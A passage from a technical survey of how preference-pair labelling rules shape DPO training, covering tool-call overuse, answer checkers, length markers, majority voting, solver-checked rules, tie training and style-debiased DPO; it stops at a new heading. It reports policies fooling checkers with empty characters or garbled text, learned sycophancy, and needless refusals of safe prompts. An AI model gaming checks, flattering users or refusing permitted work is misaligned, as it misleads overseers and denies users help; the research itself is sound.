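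But such a policy would also search when it doesn't need to, because the rule picks the answer with the search call even on easy questions.

Many models already overuse tools. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B ran Python an average of 2.2 times per problem on problems it nearly always solved without Python. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's calls from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. Later adding a small penalty for each call cut that model's calls by two-thirds and lowered its accuracy by about 1 point. Prompts are a less precise remedy. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that telling models to avoid tools also reduced calls on hard tasks that needed them.

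A policy can also learn to call a tool before it learns to use one well. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model, it made many more calls early in training while its accuracy fell. Later the calls became more useful and accuracy recovered. With more training, the model began to copy incidental habits of its teacher, such as answer length.

A better rule would depend on whether the tool made a difference. *RPO* (2025) labels the retrieval-assisted answer as preferred only when it is right, the unassisted answer is wrong, and the retrieved text contains the correct answer. In the search data, this rule would keep at most 36% of the pairs and drop all the ties.

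Zeng and colleagues instead used DPO to train models to make fewer tool calls. Among repeated attempts at the same problem, they preferred correct solutions with few calls to solutions with many. Calls fell by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, a model trained to use Python, while accuracy rose by about 1 and 3 points respectively. A developer could combine these pairs with pairs that favor the tool-assisted answer, to teach a policy to search when it would otherwise be wrong and to answer directly when it can do so correctly. Both kinds of pairs require checking the answers, so the labels would no longer depend on source alone.

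DPO can also improve how a policy uses its tool. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used it to train a model to treat code as an aid to reasoning, not a substitute for it. The model's reasoning improved, and its accuracy with code rose by 0.6 points. In *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (2025), adding several rounds of DPO to supervised fine-tuning gave better results than fine-tuning alone, with the tools available throughout.

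A developer who keeps the tool should still test the policy without it, since search services sometimes fail and some users will turn them off. Cheng and colleagues measured the 20-point drop in this kind of test.

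## Evidence on rules that check the answer itself

To build pairs with a content rule, a developer typically samples several answers to each question from one model, runs a checker on them, and pairs an answer that passes with one that fails. In math, the checker compares the final answer with a known solution, and in code, it runs tests. Lin and colleagues built pairs in much the same way in the *FLAME* pilot study, using factuality scores.

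### What the checker leaves in the pairs

Before the check, all the answers come from the same model, so no habit favors either side of the pairs. After it, a habit differs between the sides only if it goes together with passing. By Bayes' rule, the density ratio of any feature $f$ is

$$\frac{P(f)}{Q(f)} = \frac{\Pr(f \mid \text{pass})}{\Pr(f \mid \text{fail})} = \frac{\text{odds of passing, given } f}{\text{odds of passing overall}}.$$

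When the rule checks the answer itself, a high ratio means that a feature is good evidence that the answer passes, whereas under a source rule it meant that the feature was good evidence of where the answer came from.

In the search example, suppose the model writes both answers using its search tool, and a checker picks the right one. If the phrase "according to" appears in 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the ratio of the two rates is 1, so DPO should not promote the phrase.

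This works only if the answers come from one source. If the developer mixes equal numbers of answers written with and without the search tool and checks them all, 60% of the right answers were written with it, compared with 20% of the wrong ones. The phrase then appears in 49% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones, so it still predicts the label 66% of the time, down from 89% under the source rule.

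### When right answers are shorter

A feature can predict the label even if it doesn't help identify the source. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, and 70% of its right answers are short, compared with 40% of its wrong ones. Shortness alone then predicts 65% of the labels correctly, and the log-odds of being right are log 3.5, or 1.25 nats, higher for a short answer than for a long one.

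A learner that can tell short answers from long ones, but not right from wrong, would start writing short answers. With β at 1 and the original model as the reference, its share of short answers rises from 55% to 81% and its accuracy from 50% to 58%. At smaller β nearly all its answers are short, and accuracy levels off at 64%, the share of short answers that were right to begin with. (This assumes that short answers stay as reliable as before, which is doubtful if training makes the model cut its working short.)

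If the policy could recognize correct answers perfectly, correctness would account for every label and length would add nothing. But suppose it has only an internal signal that matches the checker on 70% of answers, regardless of their length. The best fit then gives the signal 1.69 nats and length 1.25. On an easier question, where the signal matches the checker 95% of the time, the signal gets 5.89 nats and length matters much less. The policy therefore relies on length most where it is least able to recognize a correct answer, which may be on the questions that need the most working.

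Moya and colleagues describe this leakage. It can occur even when every label is correct, and it persists even with unlimited data, as Thornley, Semendinger and Moya stress in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026).

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, tend to write more when they get the answer wrong. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) tested two such models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on MATH. Right answers averaged 2,460 and 2,907 tokens, and wrong ones more than 6,000. Much of that gap could arise because hard questions produce answers that are both longer and more often wrong. A content rule compares answers to the same question, so the gap within each question matters more. *ShorterBetter* (2025) measured this gap on problems that a model solved only some of the time, and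 found that wrong answers were longer by about 5,500 tokens for one model and 5,900 for another.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern well below the token limit, so answers that hit the limit don't fully explain it. But *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found no stable link for most models that aren't trained to reason at length, so the strength of the marker depends on which model writes the pairs.

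Su and colleagues also trained directly on length, using a method similar to DPO. They sampled two answers per question and always preferred the shorter one, without checking whether either was correct. Average length fell by roughly 30–60%, while accuracy fluctuated without a large drop. This is useful to a developer who wants cheaper answers, but it also suggests that shortness does little to make an answer right. A model often writes a long answer when its reasoning has gone wrong, and stopping it sooner doesn't necessarily fix the reasoning.

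### Right answers that fail the check

A checker can also create a marker by rejecting right answers in an unexpected format. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used math checkers built from handwritten rules. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of right answers. They could fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. They accepted 78% of right answers on a harder dataset and less than 60% on general science questions.

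These errors matter more as the model improves. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, and the checker misses 14% of those right answers and accepts no wrong ones. Then about 36% of the rejected answers are right. In pairs that use them, both answers are correct, and the label mostly rewards the format that the checker can read. For a model that is right half the time, the figure is 12%. Huang and colleagues also found that the checkers recognized a smaller share of right answers from stronger models.

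A language model checker helps with answer formats but has other weaknesses. Huang and colleagues had a small model review the answers that the rules had rejected, which improved the policy trained with reinforcement learning by 2.3 points on average. Some models trained specifically as checkers scored better on a fixed test set but were easier to fool during the policy's training, with simple patterns such as empty characters or garbled text. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives the policy less chance to discover such tricks, though repeated rounds of sampling and checking would bring back the risk.

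The benefit also depends on the type of answer. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), models trained about equally well with either kind of checker when the answers were mostly numbers, but the choice of checker made a large difference when the answers were more complex mathematical objects.

### Every combination of right and wrong

If DPO learns correctness from checked pairs, then reversing the labels should do harm. To test this, Lee and colleagues built four datasets from Nemotron-4B's answers to the same 3,500 math problems, and trained Nemotron-8B on them with DPO. In the first dataset, the preferred answer was right and the rejected one was wrong. In the second, both were right, and in the third, both were wrong. In the fourth, the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one was right.

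All four improved the model's math score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring right answers to wrong ones worked best and preferring wrong to wrong worked worst. These are the scores on science and other technical questions, which weren't part of the training:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 57.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.1% |
| Right | Right | 56.7% |
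| Wrong | Right | 56.6% |

The two datasets with wrong rejected answers did slightly better. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may carry over to new subjects better than learning to imitate correct solutions.

A rough calculation separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the training. If reversing the labels reverses their effect and changes nothing else, their contribution is half the difference between the right-over-wrong and wrong-over-right scores. That is at most 0.55 points in math and about 0.3 points in the other subjects. The total gain in math was 1.9 points, so most of it would have come from something other than the labels.

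Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That may be true when the chosen answers come from a better model, but it explains these results poorly because one model wrote both the chosen and the rejected answers. If Lee and colleagues assigned the roles arbitrarily when both answers were right, neither side would have better reasoning on average, the density ratio would be 1, and an ideal learner would not change. In the wrong-over-right pairs, we would expect the rejected answers to have the better reasoning, yet the model improved on both datasets.

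DPO might improve this model in ways that don't depend on the labels, for example by making its output more regular. The differences are also small enough for chance to matter. If the seven math benchmarks count equally, solving one more problem on a 30-problem competition raises the average by almost half a point. Training on the same pairs with random labels, over several seeds, would show how much of the gain depends on the labels.

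The model was also already good at math, which left little room for the labels to help. This result therefore doesn't show that correctness labels are useless, and the results for a weaker model were quite different.

### Labels from a majority vote

In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on its own answers. Their rule doesn't require known solutions. The model answers each question eight times, and each answer gets one vote for every attempt that reached the same result. The rule picks the answer with the most votes over the one with the fewest. The rule relies on the assumption that several attempts rarely reach the same wrong number.

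These are the accuracies after two rounds of training:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Preference pairs, labelled by a reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Imitating the majority answers | 56.7% | 17.0% |
| Preference pairs, labelled by majority vote | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Preference pairs, labelled with known solutions | 64.3% | 20.3% |

The vote did nearly as well as the known solutions and much better than the reward model. Part of its lead came from adding new questions written by a model and using a loss that gives more weight to pairs with a clear majority. But without either change, the vote still beat the reward model by 58.5% to 48.7% after one round on GSM8K, so the choice of labels can matter a great deal. All the preference runs also included a term that rewards imitating the chosen answers, so it matters more that those answers are right than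 it does in plain DPO.

Prasad and colleagues also varied the share of votes the chosen answer needed. On MATH, requiring only 10% gave 6,700 pairs, in which the chosen answers were right 18 percentage points more often than the rejected ones. By Curci and colleagues' measure, correctness predicts 59% of these labels. Requiring half the votes raised that figure to about 78% and gave the best model, but left 1,800 pairs. Requiring 70% improved the labels further but left fewer than 700 pairs, and the gain almost disappeared.

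Voting fails when the model's favorite answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for questions with two possible answers. If each attempt is right with probability ρ, a majority of $m$ attempts disagrees with the model's more common answer with probability at most

$$\exp\!\big(-2m(\rho - \tfrac12)^2\big).$$

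A majority vote over 33 attempts gives the wrong label at most 7% of the time on a question the model gets right 70% of the time, but at least 93% of the time on a question it gets right only 30% of the time. More attempts push these error rates closer to 0% and 100%. The votes alone don't show which case applies, because a wrong answer can win by the same margin as a right one.

Wang and colleagues used DPO in repeated rounds, with fresh answers and votes each time. Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 63.5% to 73.3% on a set of 500 MATH problems. On the 2025 AIME, a much harder competition, training collapsed for two models that started at 0.8% and 0.3%. The researchers attribute failures on some individual problems to repeated reinforcement of a wrong majority. Their method makes smaller updates when the vote is close, which limits the damage from unlucky samples but can't correct a mistake the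 model makes consistently.

*Semantic Voting* (2025) extends voting to open-ended tasks, where there is no final answer to count. It prefers the candidate with the highest voting score to the one with the lowest, and cites the robustness results of Chowdhury and colleagues to justify using DPO. Those results cover preference labels flipped at random and a loss corrected for the flips. They don't apply here because *Semantic Voting* uses the standard loss and a candidate's score depends on its content.

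### What a solver can guarantee

Some recent content rules use Z3, a solver that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to translate a problem into formal logic, run Z3 on it and then answer. A preferred transcript needs the right answer and a Z3 program that ran, wasn't trivial and represented the actual problem, so a transcript with the right answer but weak formal support can be rejected. These pairs push the policy toward well-supported answers over lucky ones, which a check of the final answer alone can't do.

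Fine-tuning on the accepted transcripts raised the share of problems that a model with 4 billion parameters answered correctly on all four attempts from 64.1% to 89.2%, and DPO then raised it to 91.7%. Ganguly and colleagues also stress that a solver checks only the program it receives. If the model leaves out a premise, Z3 can return a valid result for the wrong problem.

Lyu and Rahmani instead use Z3 to check their labeling rules. A language model fills in a form about each prompt and answer, and eight rules turn the form into a verdict. Z3 proved that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same form. A second implementation gave the same result on all 5,120 possible ways of filling in the form. No rule covers 476 of them. The stored forms are enough to recompute all 465 training labels without calling the language model again, so anyone who disputes a label can trace it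 to a particular entry or rule.

None of these guarantees covers whether the form's entries are correct. Llama 3.3 70B filled in the form for 200 prompts, and Lyu and Rahmani compared its entries with the votes of six people. The model produced a usable form for 192 prompts, and the eight failures were all harmful prompts about self-harm. On the usable forms, it matched the majority every time on whether a prompt was fictional, but only 76% of the time on whether the prompt asked for step-by-step instructions. All 43 errors on that entry were false positives.

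One such error can reverse a label. If someone asks about a sensitive topic to study it and doesn't want instructions, the rules rank a helpful answer above a refusal. If the form wrongly records a request for instructions, the rules classify the same answer as harmful and rank the refusal higher. Lyu and Rahmani had two other language models fill in the entries about the prompts, and 9–10% of the labels reversed. They didn't check the entries about the answers against human judgments.

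They then trained Gemma 4 12B with DPO and compared the rules with a judge, which was the same Llama model asked directly for a verdict. The judge reversed 93 of the 443 labels. The table gives average refusal rates over five training seeds:

| Labels | Safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Judge | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| Rules, prompt read together with each answer | 44.6% | 85.1% |
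| Rules, prompt read once by itself | 40.5% | 85.0% |

The full method cut needless refusals by 5.1 points compared with the judge, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. But most of that advantage seems to come from having the language model read the prompt without the answers. When it read the prompt together with each answer, the same rules beat the judge by only 1 point. In 291 of the 481 candidate pairs, the model then described the same prompt differently depending on which answer came with it. A judge might improve in the same way if it had to decide what the prompt asks before seeing any answer.

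The comparison also somewhat favors the rules, because Lyu and Rahmani took the pairs from those the rules had selected. They counted refusals by matching patterns in the first 400 characters, so a lower refusal rate doesn't establish that the answers were helpful or safe.

### When a check amounts to a judgment

A content rule comes close to a judgment when passing the check is nearly the same as having the intended property. For a math problem with a numerical answer, a careful judge who cared only about the result would almost always agree with the checker. A majority vote also comes close on questions the model usually gets right.

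The same check becomes a proxy if the developer wants more than it covers. A right number can follow from bad reasoning, and a program can pass every test but fail on a case that nobody included. An answer can get a high factuality score by saying very little. In each case the rule is more precise than one based on where the answer came from, but training can widen the gap between passing the check and being a good answer.

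A developer can look for that gap by reading some of the answers that passed, including ones from the trained policy. If a careful reader would reject many of them, the check has to cover the problems the reader found, because checking the same thing more accurately won't help.

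## Finding markers and changing the pairs

If no checker covers the intended property, a developer can test which features a model learns from the labels, then change the pairs so that it learns fewer of the wrong ones.

### Four tests a developer can run

The easiest test doesn't need a trained policy. The developer trains a small classifier to predict the label from style alone, such as length, headings and stock phrases, and measures its accuracy on new prompts. Curci and colleagues did this with formatting. High accuracy means that a policy could fit most of the labels without learning the intended property. It doesn't show that the policy did so, or that the features are spurious. Accuracy near 50% rules out only the features the classifier used.

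*Style over Substance* (2026) applies this kind of test to human preferences between descriptions of emotions, written by several systems whose win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. A rule that ignored the text and picked the system with the higher win rate agreed with people on 66% of pairs. On pairs of similar length, the rule did about as well as trained judge models with 7 billion parameters. Under a source rule, the writer's identity always predicts the label, so only features of the text are worth testing.

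A developer can also look for markers that nobody has thought of. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a classifier built on short strings of characters found a "[WIP]" tag in a collection of code titles. Another check compares items that share the same value of a suspected marker. A criterion whose success came from a planted token ranked items correctly 70% of the time overall but only 50% of the time within such groups, while genuine quality criteria kept their scores. Passing the statistical tests is weak evidence that a dataset is clean, because they caught only 6 of 68 known nuisance criteria, and a separate review of what each criterion measures had to catch the rest.

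Once the policy exists, the developer can score it on pairs where the marker and the property disagree. In the search example, these are the pairs in which only the wrong answer contains "according to". Moya and colleagues subtract this score from the score on pairs where the marker favors the better answer, and treat a large difference as reliance on the marker. But a policy can rely on a marker and still have learned the property. These are the shares of pairs that the three learners from the search example would rank correctly:

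| What the learner responds to | Only the right answer has the phrase | Only the wrong answer has it | Both or neither have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The phrase only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The learner that responds to both features fails completely on the disagreeing pairs, because the phrase adds about three times as much reward as correctness does. Only the last column shows that it has learned correctness at all. Filling in any of these columns requires knowing which answers are correct.

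In a third test, the developer changes an answer's style but not its content and measures how much the implicit reward changes. This requires only the probabilities of the two versions under the policy and the reference policy, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the answer is right. Moya and colleagues average the size of the change and ignore its direction, so the test also detects a policy whose implicit reward goes up when headings are added in math and down when they are added in chat.

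The rewrite may accidentally change the content, and any rewording moves the probabilities a little, so the developer should also measure the effect of a few neutral paraphrases. The implicit reward measures only what training changed, so this test wouldn't detect a habit the reference policy already had, such as opening every answer with a heading.

The test that takes the most compute is to train a second policy with every label reversed. In the heading and sycophancy experiments, the effect reversed too, so the labels must have caused it. But reversing the labels flips the property and the markers together, so the developer has to measure them separately in both policies. With β at 1 and the unassisted model as the reference, a search-rule policy that responds to both features is right 90% of the time with the rule's labels and 20% with reversed ones. A policy that responds only to the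 phrase is right 60% of the time in both runs, but its use of the phrase changes a lot. A third run with random labels is a useful baseline.

### Tools that describe the differences

These tests all work better if the developer knows what to look for. Several recent tools use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) uses preference data to train a small component that adjusts these features, so a researcher can inspect which ones it raises or lowers. Yamamoto and Kawahara, whose own method is described later in this section, cite it as evidence that preference training amplifies style more than content.

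*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on these features and uses GPT-4o to describe them. One feature responds to structured, analytical text about calculation or programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. The paper sorts features by whether they correlate with human preference. This sorting can't separate a property from its markers, because both correlate with the label.

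In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) used a simpler method. They gave GPT-4o-mini 200 pairs from each dataset and asked it to list the three most prominent differences between the answers in each pair and say which answer was better in each respect. They counted a difference as desired if it concerned one of 11 relevant qualities, such as truthfulness, and favored the chosen answer. They treated tone, sarcasm and 19 other features as irrelevant. They then compared each trained policy's answers with those of its starting model in the same way.

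In one dataset, a source rule always preferred Gemma 2 9B's answer to Mistral 7B's. In another, a reward model chose between the same answers. About 36% of the differences between preferred and rejected answers were desired under the source rule and 40% under the reward model, a gap that chance could explain. After training, 23% of the changes in Llama 3.2 1B were desired with the source rule's labels and 34% with the reward model's, a clear difference.

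This method depends on the describing model's judgment and finds only differences that are visible in the text. It would probably have missed the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found, because hardly any of the training pairs showed it.

### Revising one answer

If the two answers in a pair differ almost only in quality, the policy has few markers to learn. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for producing such pairs, called CLAIR. The policy answers a prompt, and a stronger model lightly edits the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. In one example, the revision kept the outline of an answer about Paris and corrected a count of restaurants from two to three.

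The label still comes from a source rule, because the revision is always the chosen answer. Judgment is now needed to write that answer rather than to pick it, so the model that writes it must be able to spot what is wrong with the original and fix it.

To test the method, they built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the reviser and the judge. The table gives the change in points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of hard questions with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints:

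| Chosen and rejected answers | DPO | APO-zero | Imitating the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over the policy's original | +0.55 | +7.65 | +0.65 |
| Better of two answers from the policy, by a judge | +4.00 | +4.65 | +0.65 |
| Better of two answers from other models, by a judge | +1.10 | +0.80 | −1.95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the policy's | −5.00 | −1.70 | +2.45 |

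APO-zero, the paper's alternative to the DPO loss, separately raises the implicit reward of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, whereas DPO controls only the difference. The gain of 7.65 points depends on this loss. With plain DPO, revisions did worse than a judge's choice between two of the policy's answers. On a second version of the benchmark, the two were about equal, at +5.05 and +5.20.

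Comparing the first and last rows is more useful for judging source rules, because in both GPT-4 Turbo produced the chosen answer and the policy produced the rejected one. With plain DPO, the revised pairs beat the unrevised ones by 5.6 points on the first version of the benchmark and 8.2 on the second. Imitating GPT-4 Turbo's own answers improved the policy, so the harm came from training on the contrast between the two models, not from the answers themselves.

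D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also found that the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers changed in much the same way during training on both datasets. A developer watching only those probabilities wouldn't have known that one policy was improving and the other was getting worse.

Revision reduces the differences but doesn't eliminate them. On average, a revised answer and its original shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 24% for the two models' separate answers. After DPO on the revised pairs, the policy's answers were 966 characters longer, so the reviser probably left a marker of its own.

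Under the search rule, a reviser could correct only the wrong facts in an unassisted answer and leave correct answers unchanged. This would remove both the phrase and the ties, but the policy still wouldn't learn when any other treaty was signed.

### Choosing pairs by their contrast

A developer who already has several answers to each prompt can look for a suitable pair among them. Huang and Goyal score each possible pair by the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

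$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - \tfrac12}{d_{\text{edit}} + d_{\text{prob}} + 1}.$$

The numerator grows with Δr, the amount by which a reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. In the denominator, $d_{\text{edit}}$ is the number of token edits that turn one answer into the other, and $d_{\text{prob}}$ is the difference between their log probabilities under the reference policy. If two pairs have the same reward gap, the one with half the total distance scores about twice as high.

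They trained policies on several kinds of pairs from 60,000 prompts. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B's answer always preferred to Mistral 7B's | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| Same answers, labelled by a reward model | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| One answer from each model, selected by DCRM | 16.8% | 24.5% |
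| Policy's own answers, largest reward gap | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Policy's own answers, selected by DCRM | 22.4% | 24.8% |

The source rule did worst on this measure, but on another chat benchmark it raised Llama 3.2's score by 4 points, more than the reward model's labels did. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.2 gained more from replacing the source labels with the reward model's labels than from selecting better pairs afterwards. Huang and Goyal point out that the DCRM selection also had more answers to choose from than the single pair in the row above it, so some of its advantage came from the larger pool.

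Most of the improvement here comes from the reward model. Selecting the policy's own answers by distance alone reduced Llama 2's win rate to 14.8%. DCRM also can't preserve a source rule, because it picks whichever answer the reward model scores higher, regardless of its source.

Distance also measures style only roughly. Adding "according to" changes two words, and correcting a date may change one. A solution that shows all its working is far from one that skips most of it, even if the working is what makes it better. DCRM therefore favors small edits and relies on the reward model's scores to identify which of them matter.

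### Adding ties with random labels

Moya and colleagues keep the original pairs and add new ones that make the marker less useful. In each new pair, the two answers are equal in the intended property but differ in the marker, and a coin toss decides which is labeled chosen. They call this tie training, and it works with the ordinary DPO loss.

Random labels give the ties an average marker difference of zero, so the ties don't push the policy towards or away from the marker. But each tie penalises a policy that strongly prefers one of its two answers. A policy that strongly prefers the answer with the phrase gains a little when the random label agrees and loses a lot when it doesn't. The property is the same in both answers, so the ties don't penalise a strong preference for the property.

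For small margins, a formula gives the size of the effect. Let α be the share of original pairs in the mixture, and let ρ be how much the marker varies between the answers in a tie, relative to an original pair, measured by mean squared difference. If there are several markers that vary equally and independently, then

$$\frac{\text{marker weight with ties}}{\text{marker weight without}} \le \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\rho}.$$

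With α = 0.75 and ρ = 5, the bound is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25), or 0.375, so when ties make up a quarter of the data, the marker loses at least 62.5% of its weight. As the share of ties rises, the weight approaches zero but never reaches it.

In the earlier case with one property and one marker, adding these ties changes the property's weight from 0.125/β to 0.173/β and the marker's from 0.375/β to 0.137/β. The property gains weight because the marker now accounts for less of what the two features share.

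In the hotel task, the ties paired two hotels of nearly equal value. One had all seven irrelevant details at their most impressive, and the other had them at their least impressive. Ties made up 30% of the data:

| Relation of the seven details to true value | Plain DPO | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92% | 92% |
| None | 74% | 83% |
| Reversed | 64% | 87% |

Accuracy rose by more than 22 points under the reversed correlation and did not fall on hotels like those in training. The policy was more accurate when the details were misleading than when they carried no information. A simple reduction in the marker's weight doesn't explain this difference.

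The design of the ties mattered. When the details in each tie still followed the small difference in value between the hotels, accuracy under reversal reached only 77%. Even a small share of ties helped, though. In a separate series of runs, making 10% of the data ties added 11 points, half the gain from making 50% of the data ties.

Adding ties can also make a policy worse. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered performance in translation and summarization and kept the policy closer to the reference policy. Their own versions of DPO, which give ties a separate probability, avoided the drop in performance. They didn't build their ties to isolate a marker, so the hotel policy's unchanged accuracy doesn't contradict their result. But their result does suggest that a developer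 can't safely add just any pair of equally good answers.

### Choosing which ties to add

Making good ties takes work, so it helps to know which ones will have the most effect. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues first train a policy on the original pairs, then make each candidate tie by taking a chosen answer and changing only its markers. Adding the tie changes nothing if the trained policy gives both versions the same implicit reward, but if it gives one a much higher reward, the tie corrects that preference.

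They rank the ties in two ways. One estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much a small amount of training on it would reduce the policy's reliance on the marker. This requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature. The other ranks ties by the absolute margin $|m|$ between the two versions, which requires only their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. In their theoretical model, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to

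$$m\,\tanh(m/2).$$

A tie with a margin of 2 is therefore worth about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5.

The ranking that takes less compute worked about as well as the other on the hotel task and better on a second task, where the experimenters had inserted emojis into safe and unsafe answers. On hotels with the correlation reversed, a policy trained on the 500 highest-ranked ties was 92.1% accurate, compared with 74.6% for one trained on 500 random ties. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The 300 highest-ranked hotel ties did better than 750 random ones, so ranking reduced the number of ties needed by at least 60%.

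The saving requires an extra training run, because training of the final policy starts from the beginning once the ties have been chosen. Ranking by margin is also risky outside controlled tasks. If a rewrite accidentally deletes a correct fact, the policy may rightly prefer the original by a large margin. The pair would then rank near the top, and training on it with a random label would weaken a preference the developer wants to keep.

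### Inverting pairs that differ only in style

A source rule produces many ties by itself. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) look for them in pairs where the reference answer is preferred to the model's own. They first train a model on text about a set of documents, then use DPO to improve its recall of that text. By the DPO stage, the model can already answer many of the questions correctly. For questions about a collection of stories, about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually right and differed from the reference answers only in style. Plain DPO lowers the probability of those right answers along with the wrong ones.

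Their method has three steps:

1. A judge model scores from 0 to 1 how far the rejected answer is factually right. Let $p$ be the share of pairs that score below 0.5, meaning the rejected answer is wrong.
2. Pairs with a wrong rejected answer keep their labels. In the other pairs, the method inverts the label, so that the policy learns to prefer its own right answer to the reference answer.
3. Each inverted pair gets the weight $w = p/(1-p)$.

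With $\ell(m)$ again as the ordinary DPO loss, a kept pair costs $\ell(m)$ and an inverted one costs $w\,\ell(-m)$.

The weight makes the two groups' effects on style cancel. Suppose there are five pairs: two are kept because the rejected answer is wrong, and three are inverted because the answers differ only in style, so $w$ is 2/3. If every reference answer differs from every model answer in the same style, the kept pairs push towards that style with a strength of 2, and the inverted pairs push against it with a strength of 3 × 2/3 = 2. Only the push towards the correct facts remains. The cancellation is exact at the first training step, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair.

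The full method also adds a penalty if a right answer becomes less probable than at the start, and mixes in general preference data. It leaves out the token that ends each answer because, in early runs, the inverted pairs taught the model not to stop writing.

The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the stories, and on questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year:

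| | Stories, Llama 3 8B | Dated facts, Llama 3.1 8B | Dated facts, Qwen3 8B | Dated facts, Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers that were wrong | 33% | 15% | 13% | 73% |
| Before DPO | 56.2% | 88.5% | 84.4% | 68.4% |
| After plain DPO | 56.0% | 73.8% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
| After style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% | 89.0% | 91.6% |

On the dated facts, plain DPO did the most harm to Qwen3, whose rejected answers were most often right, and the least to Gemma 4, whose rejected answers were most often wrong. The gain on the stories is less certain. Over three seeds, the best checkpoints averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The dated-fact results come from one seed.

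### Dropping, randomising or inverting the ties

Yamamoto and Kawahara tried dropping the story pairs that differ only in style, but their best result was 56.8%, well within seed-to-seed variation of the starting score. The remaining pairs still differ in style as well as in fact.

The search example shows why dropping the ties doesn't help. Suppose someone identifies every pair whose answers are equally correct, which is 58% of the data. A learner that responds to both features and fits the changed dataset as well as possible would end up with these rewards, in nats:

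| Treatment of the ties | Correctness | The phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule's labels | 1.79 | 5.28 |
| Drop them | 1.79 | 5.28 |
| Give them random labels | 1.53 | 0.57 |
| Invert them with weight 0.72 | 2.39 | −0.87 |

Random labels remove most of the phrase's reward, and the learner now ranks a right answer without the phrase above a wrong answer with it. Inversion goes further and trains the learner to avoid the phrase. The kept and inverted pairs have opposite effects on the phrase's reward, and these cancel at the first step. As the policy learns correctness, the kept pairs lose gradient weight. Correctness can't explain the labels on the inverted pairs, so those pairs continue to lower the phrase's reward.

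Something similar seems to have happened on the stories. The rejected answers were on average two to three and a half times as long as the reference answers, and most pairs were inverted. The policy's own answers grew from 28 words before DPO to 200 at the best checkpoint and 382 at the end. By then, 14% of them repeated themselves up to the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore recommend limiting training. The longer answers may also explain part of the improvement, because the policy had begun recalling the relevant part of the story before choosing an option.

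The method depends heavily on its judge, gpt-5-mini. When the judge compared only the two answers, it marked about 11% of the rejected answers to the multiple-choice questions as wrong. When it also had the source story, it marked about 33% as wrong, which raises the weight of an inverted pair from 0.12 to 0.5. If the judge misses an error, the method trains the policy to prefer a wrong answer to the right one. The same judge graded the answers about dated facts, and nobody checked its scores by hand.

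The judge's comparison also assumes that the chosen answer is right. This is reasonable for a reference answer but not for one that a model wrote after a search. In 6% of the search pairs, the chosen answer is wrong and the rejected one is right. A judge that checked only for agreement would keep the wrong label on these pairs.

### Correcting for length

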